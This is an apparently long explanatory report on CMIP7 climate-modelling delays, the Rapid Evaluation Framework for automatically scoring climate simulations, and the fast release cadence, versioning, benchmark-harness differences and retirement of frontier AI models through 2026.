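The scenario data were also released in stages. The teams preparing land use, ozone and nitrogen data could not produce all the scenarios at once, so CMIP put the highest and one of the lowest first, called High and Very Low. These two show how the models behave at opposite ends of the range, and they let researchers on regional climate and impacts start before the rest are ready. Meanwhile the list of scenarios was still changing. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the protocol,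 renamed two scenarios and added a seventh after public comments on the draft. It appeared on 7 April, a week before CMIP announced the last inputs for High and Very Low. In the same announcement, CMIP warned that an earlier emissions release had set all emissions from burning vegetation to zero. Centres that had used those values needed to run the scenarios again.

The archive was also late, but it wasn't the only cause of the data delay. In December 2025 its developers moved their target date, saying that no CMIP7 data were ready to publish yet.

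| What centres were waiting for | Expected | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone and nitrogen data for the control run | end of April 2025, then end of June | by 29 October 2025 |
| Ozone and nitrogen data for the historical run | end of August 2025 | by 29 October 2025, with ozone corrected in February 2026 |
| All inputs for the High and Very Low scenarios | January 2026 | 14 April 2026 |
| Archive open for CMIP7 data | end of 2025, then February, 11 May and 1 June 2026 | 4 June 2026 |

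After the archive opened, a centre still had to register its institution, describe its model on a standard form and wait for volunteers to review the description before it could publish. CMIP advised starting this about a month before preparing the data. The files also had to pass format checks. These steps take no supercomputer time, and they should prevent some of the documentation and data errors that followed the rush in CMIP6.

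CMIP's published timeline, labelled a live document, was in its third version by July 2025 (CMIP, 2025). About 14 centres said in a November 2025 survey that they intended to deliver their control, historical, High and Very Low runs by 1 July 2026. By 14 April 2026, researchers at ISIMIP, a project that feeds climate output into models of climate impacts, were asking centres for unpublished historical runs so they could begin preparing. They hoped to be in time for the IPCC.

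In May 2026 Dingley and colleagues expected the first CMIP7 datasets by summer and recommended broader publication by the end of the year. More than 30 centres were due to contribute. On 16 November 2026 EERIE, a European ocean and climate modelling project, held a session on results from data in the archive "or on the way", as announced in its *All things CMIP7* (2026). The organisers of a January 2027 workshop at CLIVAR, a research programme on the ocean and climate, plan to analyse whatever simulations are available by then.

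The fast track took 33 months from the first proposal to an archive ready for data. The part that depends on the forcing teams got only modestly shorter. In CMIP6, a little over two years passed between the choice of projects and the last official release of historical forcings. In CMIP7, the equivalent period was 19 months, or 23 counting the corrected ozone data. Cutting the list of experiments reduced the modelling centres' work, but a centre running only one historical simulation still needs nearly the same inputs as one running fifty experiments.

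### An assessment without a date

The fast track exists to serve the IPCC's seventh assessment. Dingley and colleagues noted in May 2026 that drafting of the assessment was already under way while countries still disputed its publication dates. CMIP says the DECK and the fast track cannot have a definitive schedule until the IPCC approves one for Working Group I.

People have had to plan around guesses about the IPCC's timetable. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) puts the next report in 2028 or 2029. CLIVAR wants its January workshop to lead to papers before an IPCC deadline of 15 March 2027, which would leave participants about nine weeks. That date is probably a working assumption, because CMIP treats the timetable as undecided.

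With separate schedules, a change in the IPCC's dates affects the fast track and the groups that depend on it, but a project on past ice ages can carry on. The fast track and the ice-age project still share staff and computers, so a centre that is late with its scenarios may postpone its ice-age runs without being asked to.

### Should some climate modelling become a service?

Some climate scientists favour sustained modelling over a better research timetable. Dunne and colleagues cite Schmidt and colleagues (2023), Jakob and colleagues (2023) and Stevens (2024) as arguing that it might meet the needs of assessments and climate services better than CMIP does. *The need to operationalize climate modelling*, by Jakob, Gettelman and Pitman, calls for an operational system. Such a system has permanent staff who deliver a specified product on a schedule, as a weather service does. Researchers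 on temporary grants can produce excellent simulations, but their funding and careers mostly reward new findings, and repeating last year's simulation with one more year of data adds little that is new.

Hewitt, Flato and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provision of regularly updated climate data*, accept much of this. They write that research needs flexibility, while people applying the results need consistency. Governments and businesses already rely on CMIP output to assess climate risks, although CMIP remains a research activity. Most need only a narrow part of that output, since historical simulations and projections are by far the most downloaded data. A regular service could concentrate on those and leave the more experimental work alone.

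Long gaps between phases also leave the simulations out of date. The historical runs in CMIP6 stop in 2014, so anyone comparing those models with later observations has to use scenario runs, which rely on projected inputs. If a model misses a recent trend, part of the error may come from emissions or volcanic activity that differed from the projections.

Dunne and colleagues reply that the capacity for sustained modelling doesn't exist yet. No single centre, national body or international body has the necessary models and infrastructure. Forcing teams, modelling centres and archive operators lack long-term funding for this work and depend on national grants with differing priorities. Hewitt and Dunne helped write both papers and lead the CMIP Panel, so they know these limits at first hand, but they also have an interest in CMIP keeping a central role. Still, the delays of 2025 and 2026 support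 their practical point, because a community that struggled to supply one set of inputs for one deadline could not easily have promised a set every year.

Their critics can also use that evidence to argue that the struggle came from running a service on research funding. The two sides disagree less about the aim than about how soon it could be achieved and who would pay for it.

Hewitt and colleagues propose that CMIP or a successor service extend the historical forcings each year, and that centres produce matching simulations. New projections would come every five years, in step with the Global Stocktake, the regular review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. Centres wouldn't need a new model for every round. They would first prototype the annual forcings, then look at projections, and eventually move both into a semi-operational system separate from CMIP's research. In its slides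 on a sustained mode, CMIP (2024) rules out updating as often as a weather forecast and suggests updates that are "annual or longer".

An annual update could need very little computing. At ten simulated years a day, adding one year takes under two and a half hours if a centre can resume its historical run where it stopped. But if the inputs for past decades are corrected, as they were for ozone, the centre has to rerun the simulation from 1850, which takes another 17 days. An annual service would need a rule for whether to correct a known error right away or leave it until the next full revision.

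Forcings are the obvious place to start because every other step depends on them. In August 2025 Naik and other CMIP scientists called for forcings to be released annually instead of every five to seven years, according to CMIP's *Need for regular and sustained forcings data highlighted in Nature comment* (2025). In her 2026 slides, *CMIP*, O'Rourke lists what a sustained system would require: dedicated staff instead of donated time, suitable governance, and a change of culture from research timelines to operational delivery. She adds that the European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service planned to invite bids that April for supplying historical forcings operationally. Such a contract would pay a supplier to have the forcings ready before modelling centres need them.

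## The Rapid Evaluation Framework: automatic evaluation of published simulations

After a centre publishes its CMIP7 output, the Rapid Evaluation Framework (REF) can evaluate it automatically. The REF is open source software that runs a standard set of comparisons between climate models and observations and posts the results on a public website. Previously, evaluating climate models could take months and require downloading terabytes of data, according to CMIP's *Scientists launch open-access framework to rapidly evaluate next-generation climate models* (2026). The REF automates much of that work, but it doesn't shorten the wait for forcings or the time a centre needs to run its model.

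### One simulation, one diagnostic

Hoffman and colleagues, who designed and built the REF, call each of its comparisons a diagnostic. A diagnostic usually compares a model's output with a reference dataset, which is a best estimate of the real quantity. Each diagnostic contains one or more metrics, such as the average error, which the software can convert into scores between 0 and 1.

Climate-REF's *Concepts*, a guide from the software's developers, explains that the REF works out which calculations to run, uses existing evaluation packages to run them, and records the results. The first version uses ESMValTool and the PCMDI Metrics Package, both used in CMIP6, along with ILAMB for the land and IOMB for the ocean. These packages were not designed to work together, and each already had users elsewhere, so the developers had to connect them while changing them as little as possible.

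Once a centre has published the historical run of a new model, one of the REF's diagnostics checks the run's gross primary production, the amount of carbon that plants take up through photosynthesis. A model that gets this wrong may also miscalculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air, and therefore how much the planet warms.

The REF starts by ingesting new simulation output. Two data centres, one in the UK and one in the US, have committed to hosting it for the ESGF archive. When new files arrive there, the archive sends a notice or the REF finds them in a periodic check. The REF then records each file's metadata in a database, including the model, experiment, variable and years covered. It skips output that breaks CMIP's naming and metadata rules, because the software has to combine files correctly without a person to work out what a mislabelled file contains.

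Next, a program called the solver compares the database with each diagnostic's requirements. For gross primary production, a table in Hoffman and colleagues lists three monthly variables from a historical simulation: gross primary production, rainfall and near-surface air temperature. Other diagnostics need more than one experiment. Estimating a model's climate sensitivity, for example, requires both the control run and the run with quadrupled carbon dioxide. If the centre publishes its historical run first, the results for gross primary production can appear well before the climate sensitivity estimate.

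The solver also checks whether the REF has already done the calculation. It computes a hash from the input datasets, which is a short code that almost always changes when the inputs do. If the database already has a successful result with the same hash, the solver skips the calculation. For a new model it finds no match, so it adds the calculation to a queue.

A worker, a program that carries out queued calculations, then runs the ILAMB diagnostic. Each package has its own workers, so the operators can add more for a package with a long queue. ILAMB compares the simulated production with reference data using several metrics. The bias is the average difference between the model and the observations, and the root mean square error is the square root of the average squared difference. If a model is one unit too high over half the land and one unit too low over the other half, its bias is 0 but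 its root mean square error is 1. ILAMB also compares the timing of the seasonal cycle and checks whether simulated production varies with temperature as observed production does.

Finally, the REF stores the numbers and figures and publishes them on a dashboard and through an API, which lets other programs request them. Users can see which datasets went into a calculation and download its figures, data and log. This should especially help researchers without fast connections or large computers. Jared Lewis, who led the delivery team, told CMIP that such results would have saved him months over his career.

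Hoffman and colleagues present plant diagnostic results for two CMIP6 models. In CanESM5-1, global plant production peaks too high and too late in the year. ACCESS-ESM1-5 gets the global timing about right, but its seasonal swing is too weak. Its good global timing is little help to someone studying tropical forests, because in the tropics the model produces too much plant growth and its timing is less accurate. Maps show that in some places production peaks four months or more too early or too late.

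### Repeating a calculation

Results can go out of date. If the centre replaces a faulty file with a new version, the hash changes and the solver schedules the calculation again. The same happens when a new version of the observations arrives. The REF groups all the runs of one diagnostic for the same model and experiment to check whether the latest result uses the latest data.

Climate-REF says that if a worker runs out of memory or crashes, the REF retries the calculation the next time the solver runs. If the diagnostic's own code fails, the REF does not keep retrying on the same data, since it would probably hit the same bug. Someone has to fix the code and ask for a rerun.

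Climate-REF's *Changelog* (2026), which records every software release, shows that developers also revised the diagnostics through the autumn of 2026. In October, for instance, they changed the averaging period for one ozone diagnostic from 2005–2014 to 1990–2000 and switched the El Niño diagnostics to newer reference data. Scores from before and after such a change are not strictly comparable, but the developers can raise a diagnostic's version number, which makes the solver recalculate existing results with the new method.

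The REF can recalculate results because it works from stored output and never runs a climate model. In 2026 it can apply a revised test to a CMIP6 model from 2019, even if the modelling centre has stopped using that model, as long as the archive holds the variables the test needs. An AI evaluator can't run a revised test on a model that its developer has withdrawn.

### What the first version covers

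The diagnostics fall into five subject areas, which CMIP calls realms. After a survey in September 2024 and discussions with observation specialists, the task team in charge of the REF agreed on 29 diagnostics, and the first version includes 25 of them.

| Realm | Agreed | First version | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean and sea ice | 6 | 5 | Atlantic overturning circulation, sea ice area |
| Land and land ice | 7 | 8 | gross primary production, runoff, snow cover |
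| Atmosphere | 7 | 5 | seasonal cycles, effect of clouds on radiation |
| Earth system | 5 | 5 | climate sensitivity, warming per unit of carbon emitted |
| Impacts and adaptation | 4 | 2 | climate at set levels of warming, conditions for fire |
| Total | 29 | 25 | |

The developers dropped the diagnostics for ocean heat content, large atmospheric waves, and the spread between repeated runs of the same model because none of the packages had code for them. They also moved one diagnostic from the atmosphere realm to the land realm and merged another into the El Niño diagnostic. The realm most relevant to people who plan for climate impacts lost half its diagnostics. Reusing existing packages probably saved a lot of time, but the available code then partly determined what the REF could evaluate.

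The total of 25 is only a rough guide to the scope, because some entries contain many calculations. The entry on seasonal cycles and averages in the atmosphere, for example, covers 12 variables. The REF's part of the CMIP7 data request lists 80 variables, so a centre can check in advance what to save. Many are on a list of the variables researchers used most in CMIP6, so most centres would probably save them anyway.

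Some Earth system diagnostics, such as equilibrium climate sensitivity, describe how a model behaves but have no observations to compare with, so the REF can't assess whether they are correct. Simulating equilibrium climate sensitivity directly could take thousands of model years, so the REF estimates it from the quadrupling experiment. It plots the energy imbalance at the top of the atmosphere against the warming so far, fits a straight line, and finds the warming at which the imbalance would reach zero.

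Hoffman and colleagues say that the first version analyses only monthly averages, although their table gives a daily variable for snow cover. Monthly data are enough for seasonal cycles and long-term trends, but they hide most extremes, since a month of steady drizzle and a dry month with one violent storm can have the same average rainfall. Fire risk indices normally use daily weather, so the developers partly worked around this limit by building one for monthly data. Analysing storm tracks, tropical cyclones and heatwaves will require later versions that can read daily or more frequent output.

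The observations must also meet certain conditions. They come mainly through obs4MIPs, a project that distributes observational data in the same format as CMIP output. The REF requires open licences, and where a dataset didn't have one, the delivery team asked its provider for permission. The team also wants each dataset to extend to at least the end of 2016, because the CMIP7 historical runs continue to 2021. Six of the 28 reference datasets in Hoffman and colleagues end earlier, and five of those are land datasets. WECANN, one of the references for gross primary production, covers only 2007 to 2015. Extending the historical run by seven years, from 2014 to 2021, therefore adds only one year to that comparison.

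### Testing a model before publishing it

A centre can also install the REF on its own computers and evaluate output that it hasn't published. The software runs on anything from a desktop to a supercomputer. In this offline mode, someone at the centre ingests the files and starts the solver by hand, but the diagnostics are the same as in the public system.

The developers deliberately made the offline mode less strict. Output still has to be in the standard file format, but the software does not check the names of models and experiments against CMIP's official lists. A centre can therefore test an unregistered model version that it never intends to publish.

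A centre testing a new formula for clouds can run the old and new versions of its model through the same experiment and evaluate both with the REF to see whether the clouds have improved and whether anything else has got worse. It may not need the full historical run, because Hoffman and colleagues list AMIP among the experiments for all five atmospheric diagnostics. At ten simulated years a day, an AMIP run takes just over four days, compared with about 17 for the historical run. But AMIP uses observed sea temperatures, so it won't reveal a problem in the simulated ocean.

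By testing before publication, a centre can also fix mistakes, such as a variable that is inconsistent with the others, before thousands of users download the file. The developers hoped that centres would help improve the software in return. CMIP's *Launch of the Rapid Evaluation Framework!* (2025) asked centres to try it on unpublished output and share their data, so that the CMIP7 version would be ready by March 2026.

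Preparing the files takes the most work. Centres often use their own formats and diagnostics for everyday development, so they may have to convert each test run before the REF can read it. *Climate - Rapid Evaluation Framework CMIP7 Quality Checklist* (2026) adds that the REF is fully functional only if the output meets the separate requirements of all the packages. A centre that tests many versions would want to automate this conversion, and its files should then already be close to what the archive requires when it decides to publish.

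Unless the centre shares these offline results, outsiders see only the version it chose to publish and don't know how many others it tried. A centre could tune its model to score well, but Hoffman and colleagues argue that the reference datasets disagree with one another and that a model bound by physics can't satisfy so many diagnostics at once.

### Forty months to build

Evaluating a model may be quick with the REF, but building the REF took more than three years.

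| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | CMIP Panel calls for members of a benchmarking task team |
| May 2024 | Task team designs the REF at a workshop, after a survey with 152 responses |
| July 2024 | CMIP Panel approves the design |
| October 2024 | Software development begins |
| March 2025 | Developers test a prototype at the UK Met Office |
| May 2025 | Beta version |
| October 2025 | Version for CMIP6 data |
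| March 2026 | Version for CMIP7 data |
| August 2026 | Hoffman and colleagues publish their paper |

In the first 18 months, the task team produced no software design. It began by reviewing evaluation methods and existing packages, and only later saw an opportunity to build evaluation into the publication process. Once development started, it took 12 months to release a version for CMIP6 data and another five to release one for CMIP7. That is fast for an international project with three teams of package developers, and it would hardly have been possible without years of earlier work on the packages.

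The developers were also testing on old data. The archive held plenty of CMIP6 output, so they could try the whole process before any CMIP7 model was available. They had hoped to have the REF ready for the Assessment Fast Track in October 2025. The CMIP7 version came five months later, but almost three months before CMIP announced that the archive could accept CMIP7 data, so the delay probably did not affect users.

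The paper took 14 months from submission to publication and appeared five months after the CMIP7 version. The software and its documentation were already public, so users didn't have to wait for the paper.

Maintenance is less secure. The European Space Agency and the US Department of Energy paid for the initial work, and several organisations contributed staff time. According to the *Rapid Evaluation Framework development timeline* (2025), a core project of the World Climate Research Programme then takes over further development. A new scientific panel will set priorities, but Hoffman and colleagues expect contributors will probably have to find their own funding. The teams that supply forcings work under similar arrangements, and an evaluation service that depends on short grants could have the same problems.

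### How fast is it in practice?

Hoffman and colleagues say the aim is assessment in "near-real-time", but neither they nor CMIP appears to have published measured run times. Since the 13 August 2026 release, the software has recorded the time and memory each calculation uses, so the developers may have the figures.

Climate-REF reports that a September update made the diagnostics for several large-scale patterns of atmospheric variability run about 40 times faster. Without a starting figure, this could mean that a calculation went from 40 minutes to one or from 40 hours to one. The speedup does suggest that computing time was not trivial before, at least for these diagnostics. Users also have to wait for the new files to reach a host data centre and for a worker to become free, so run times alone would not give the full evaluation lag.

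There also appears to be no public count of the CMIP7 models the REF had processed by December 2026. Output from at least one model, UKESM1-3-LL, had been published by October, when the developers started using it in their software tests.

CMIP's rule is that nobody should use the REF to judge the CMIP7 models as a group until it has results from at least three modelling centres and three models. From then until both numbers exceed 20, the dashboard carries a warning that the results are preliminary. More than 30 centres were due to contribute, so the higher threshold is achievable, but the warning could last for months if they publish slowly. The rule is sensible for statements such as "CMIP7 models are too warm over the Southern Ocean", which could change a good deal with the next few models. A centre can compare its own model with observations without waiting for the others.

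Real CMIP7 data also exposed problems in the March version. Until September, the software looked for files only ten folders deep. CMIP7's folders go deeper, so a search from the top of a CMIP7 collection found nothing. Published CMIP7 output can also have the atmosphere and ocean on different grids, so the developers had to adjust two diagnostics that combine them. The description "CMIP7-ready" was therefore a little optimistic. The developers had mostly been testing with CMIP6 files converted to resemble CMIP7 output, because they had nothing else to test with.

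Other errors affected the results themselves. In October the developers fixed two diagnostics, on clouds and sea ice, that had swapped the model's data with the observations whenever the model's name came later in the alphabet. They later fixed another diagnostic that could report the observed trend as the model's. An automatic system can repeat such a mistake for dozens of models before anyone notices, while a researcher's mistake affects one paper. But the code and the list of corrections are public, and a single fix corrects every affected result once the system has rerun the calculations.

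REF releases from early September to late October could record the wrong input datasets for some calculations. Upgrading the software does not correct the existing records, so operators have to run a separate repair program. These errors matter for the IPCC because the task group that advises it on data wants every figure caption in the seventh assessment to refer to a detailed record of the data behind the figure. Authors who use a figure from the REF need to know exactly which files produced it.

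### What a score can support

Most of the diagnostics ignore uncertainty in the observations. If one model's rainfall is 0.2 millimetres a day above the reference and another's is 0.3 above, the first gets the better result, even when the reference could be wrong by 0.4 and nobody can tell which model is closer to the truth. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge the problem and explain that many datasets lack complete and accurate error information, which their providers are best placed to supply. The delivery team has written rules for adding this information to the files, and future versions of the framework are supposed to compare models with several reference datasets for the same quantity.

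Chance also affects the results. A climate model generates its own weather and El Niño events, and their timing need not match that of the real ones. The REF therefore has to compare long-term statistics, such as the average strength of a pattern or how much it varies. Over a short period, these statistics can differ noticeably between two runs of the same model. The first version gives no uncertainty range for this, and one of the three diagnostics that the developers dropped would have shown the spread between runs. The developers call the problem a priority for later versions. Until then, users can check several runs of a model, if its modelling centre has published them, before treating a small difference as real.

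CMIP and the developers insist that the scores are not meant to separate good models from bad ones. One model may simulate rainfall well and sea surface temperature poorly, while another does the reverse, so the better choice depends on the study. But the CMIP Panel supported the REF partly because it would help people choose models, such as a regional modelling group that can use only five global models and must reject the rest.

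Hoffman and colleagues try to reconcile these aims by asking users to choose models on the measures and regions that matter for their study, and to examine the maps and graphs behind each score. The tropical errors in ACCESS-ESM1-5 show why this is good advice. But many people will use the dashboard because they don't have time for a detailed evaluation, and some will surely average the scores and pick the models at the top. CMIP can discourage this but can't prevent it, since anyone can download the scores.

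The authors also say that the REF cannot replace research into why models behave as they do. Plant growth may peak too late in a model because the rain comes late, the soil dries out too slowly, or the plants respond wrongly to temperature. The diagnostic can compare production with rainfall and temperature, which may narrow the possibilities. To find the cause, researchers still have to examine the processes in detail, and often change one part of the model and run it again. With the REF, they can learn soon after a simulation is published that there is something to investigate, but the investigation may take as long as it did in CMIP6.

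## Frontier AI releases in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released 25 flagship models between February 2025 and November 2026. For most of that time, climate modelling centres were waiting for a complete set of inputs for CMIP7.

### A release calendar

The count of 25 depends on what qualifies as a flagship. The calendar below includes each numbered version of a developer's top general-purpose reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in intermediate text before answering. It leaves out smaller and cheaper models, "Pro" versions that run the same model with more computing power, and models never released beyond selected partners.

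Most of the dates up to June 2026 come from a table kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's later dates come from its own list of releases. Anthropic's later dates are based on its *Model deprecations*, which gives the earliest day each model could retire, apparently one year after its release. The date of Google's latest release comes from 9to5Google (2026), *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. The calendar runs to late November for OpenAI and to early October for Anthropic and Google.

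| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar) |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | o3 (16 Apr) | Claude Opus 4 (22 May) | |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | GPT-5 (7 Aug) | Opus 4.1 (5 Aug) | |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb) |
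| Apr–Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) | Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Claude Fable 5 (9 Jun) | |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | GPT-5.6 (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep) | Opus 5 (24 Jul), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (22 Sep) | Gemini 4 Argon (30 Sep, restricted at first) |
| Oct–Dec 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | | |

The table below lists the intervals between these dates. The last row stops at the end of September so that it covers the same period for all three developers.

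| Developer | Flagships | Median interval | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | 56 days | 28 days | 113 days |
| Anthropic | 11 | 57.5 days | 12 days | 111 days |
| Google | 4 | 223 days | 93 days | 238 days |
| All three together | 24 | 17 days | 0 days | 98 days |

Google's median is based on only three intervals, so it doesn't mean much. The other two medians depend on which models are counted. GPT-5.3 Codex is mainly a coding model, and without it OpenAI's median rises to 76 days. Anthropic's median falls to about 40 days if its mid-size Sonnet models are counted throughout.

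Anthropic seems to have sped up a great deal. Its flagship releases were at least 70 days apart before April 2026 and have been at most 45 days apart since. Much of the change comes from adding Fable as a second flagship line alongside Opus. Opus releases alone have sped up less, with the last three intervals at 42, 57 and 60 days.

An evaluator who follows only OpenAI or only Anthropic therefore has about eight weeks between flagship releases. One who follows all three developers has a median of 17 days and an average of 25. If that evaluator spends ten weeks on a model, about three more flagships will be released before the work is finished.

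Flagship releases also cluster. No flagship appeared for 98 days after GPT-5, and then four came out in four weeks. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. A team with just enough staff for the average rate would fall behind in a month like September 2026, when four flagships came out.

Even the date of a single release can be uncertain. According to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*, OpenAI's Business and Pro customers started getting GPT-6 Astra a day after the launch, and Plus customers a few hours after that. OpenAI's list dates a wider rollout of GPT-6 to ChatGPT users to 7 October, more than a month after the first date. The calendar uses the earliest date in each case.

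### How long a model stays in front

Many new versions don't advance the frontier. Epoch AI measured how long each model led its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 new leaders through June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

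The scores and release dates in Epoch's table imply this sequence of leaders since August 2025:

| Model | Took the lead | Days in the lead | Index score | Margin over the previous leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 61 | 150.0 | |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 42 | 150.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 23 | 153.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 56 | 154.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 28 | 155.9 | 1.1 |
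| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 49 | 157.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | still leading in June | 161.3 | 3.4 |

In the same period, the three developers released 13 of the flagships in the calendar. Six set a record, either directly or through a Pro version released the same day. The other seven were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and all five of Anthropic's flagships.

Some record-setting models lead by tiny margins, so an evaluator who tested only those models could save a lot of work but would miss others worth testing. GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5 by half a point, although the uncertainty range on its score is 147 to 157. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June 2026 and missed the lead by 0.3 points, but it would still be worth testing. Epoch AI acknowledges that it counts any increase as a change of leader, and that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant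 increases.

The lead also changes hands between companies less often than the seven-week figure suggests. In *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder interprets Epoch's finding as a sign of much fiercer competition. That is probably right over the whole period, but six of the last seven leading models came from OpenAI, which held the top place from December 2025 until at least June 2026. A choice of supplier therefore stays reasonable for longer than seven weeks, though a safety evaluator has to test each new leading model whoever made it.

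All 17 leaders appeared during the 33 months between the first proposal for CMIP7's Assessment Fast Track and the opening of the archive. The REF went from its design workshop in May 2024 to a version for CMIP7 data in 22 months. At least 12 models took the lead in that time, starting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and ending with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Epoch's record is shorter than a seven-year CMIP phase. At the same rate, about 50 models would take the lead during such a phase, though there is no particular reason to expect the rate to hold that long.

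Non-flagship models come out even more often. In the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Cyber. GPT-6.1 Sol came out only seven days after GPT-6 Sol. These models matter to evaluators because many people will use them instead of the flagship. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's token price.

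### What counts as a version

Evaluators can add a model to an intercomparison only if they can identify what they tested. CMIP centres register each model and describe it on a standard form, whereas an AI model's public name identifies it much less precisely.

Some names cover several models over time. Epoch's table lists the November 2024, January 2025 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o separately, and labels one Gemini 2.5 Pro "Jun 2025" to distinguish it from earlier versions. A user who asked for "GPT-4o" in January and again in April could have used different models without noticing.

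Developers offer dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, which are meant to stay fixed. They also offer undated aliases, such as gpt-5-mini, which they can later point to a different snapshot. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asks whether the alias will still work after the snapshot is shut down, and which model it would then point to. An evaluator who records only the alias may be unable to tell later which model produced the results.

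Most current reasoning models let the user choose how much effort they spend on a problem before answering, which increases the number of versions. Epoch's table lists Claude Opus 4.6 with at least five settings, from no thinking to maximum effort, though all have the same index score. It also lists pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 separately from the released one, and some open-weight models once for each company that hosts them.

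Safeguards are another source of variation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before the launch, classified Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards before release. In November it added GPT-6 Cyber, which endoflife.date lists as a separate model. If the public Astra fails an evaluator's hacking tasks, people deciding who should have access need to know whether it lacked the ability or a safeguard stopped it.

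The settings that evaluators can control also change between releases. Evaluators have often fixed a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to make results easier to reproduce. Anthropic's Claude models from version 4.7 on return an error if a user changes the temperature from the default, so a test protocol that sets a different temperature for older Claude models can't run unchanged on the newer ones.

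### One model, two scores

The harness can matter more than any of this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by playing. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports that on the day of its release the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

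The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model. Between moves, the model can carry forward only the notes it has chosen to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six effort settings:

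| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. At the same setting, the gap between the two harnesses is 36 to 81 points. Effort makes a big difference on the Standard harness and almost none on the Provider Adapter. Astra scored far higher with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

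Higher-scoring runs also cost less. On the Standard harness, the run at maximum effort cost about $26,000, compared with almost $50,000 for the run with no reasoning. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000. For games that the model solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter was about 3.7 times faster and used half the tokens.

OpenAI had been making a similar point since July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved when the harness retained its reasoning and compacted its conversations. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the claim that these settings matter a lot.

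Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the news site TNW reports that a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% used the Provider Adapter for Astra and the Standard harness for Sol. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, still a very large jump for two models released eight weeks apart.

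ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Publishing both doubles the number of test conditions, so a rolling intercomparison that covered all six effort settings would need 12 runs for every new model.

### When old models disappear

Evaluators often have little more than a year after a model's release to run new tests on it.

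On 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers that it would remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November, 14 months after the model's release. Claude Opus 4.1 had left the API exactly a year after its release, and Claude Opus 4 after less than 13 months. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring public models, and says it retires them to free up capacity for new ones. One downside it lists is that researchers lose access to the models for "ongoing and comparative studies".

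OpenAI gave longer notice, though its removals will be a bigger loss. According to Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters*, the company announced on 11 June 2026 that it would remove six snapshots on 11 December. They include o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which all appear to have led Epoch's index in 2025. After that date, nobody can run new tests on the six snapshots through OpenAI's own API.

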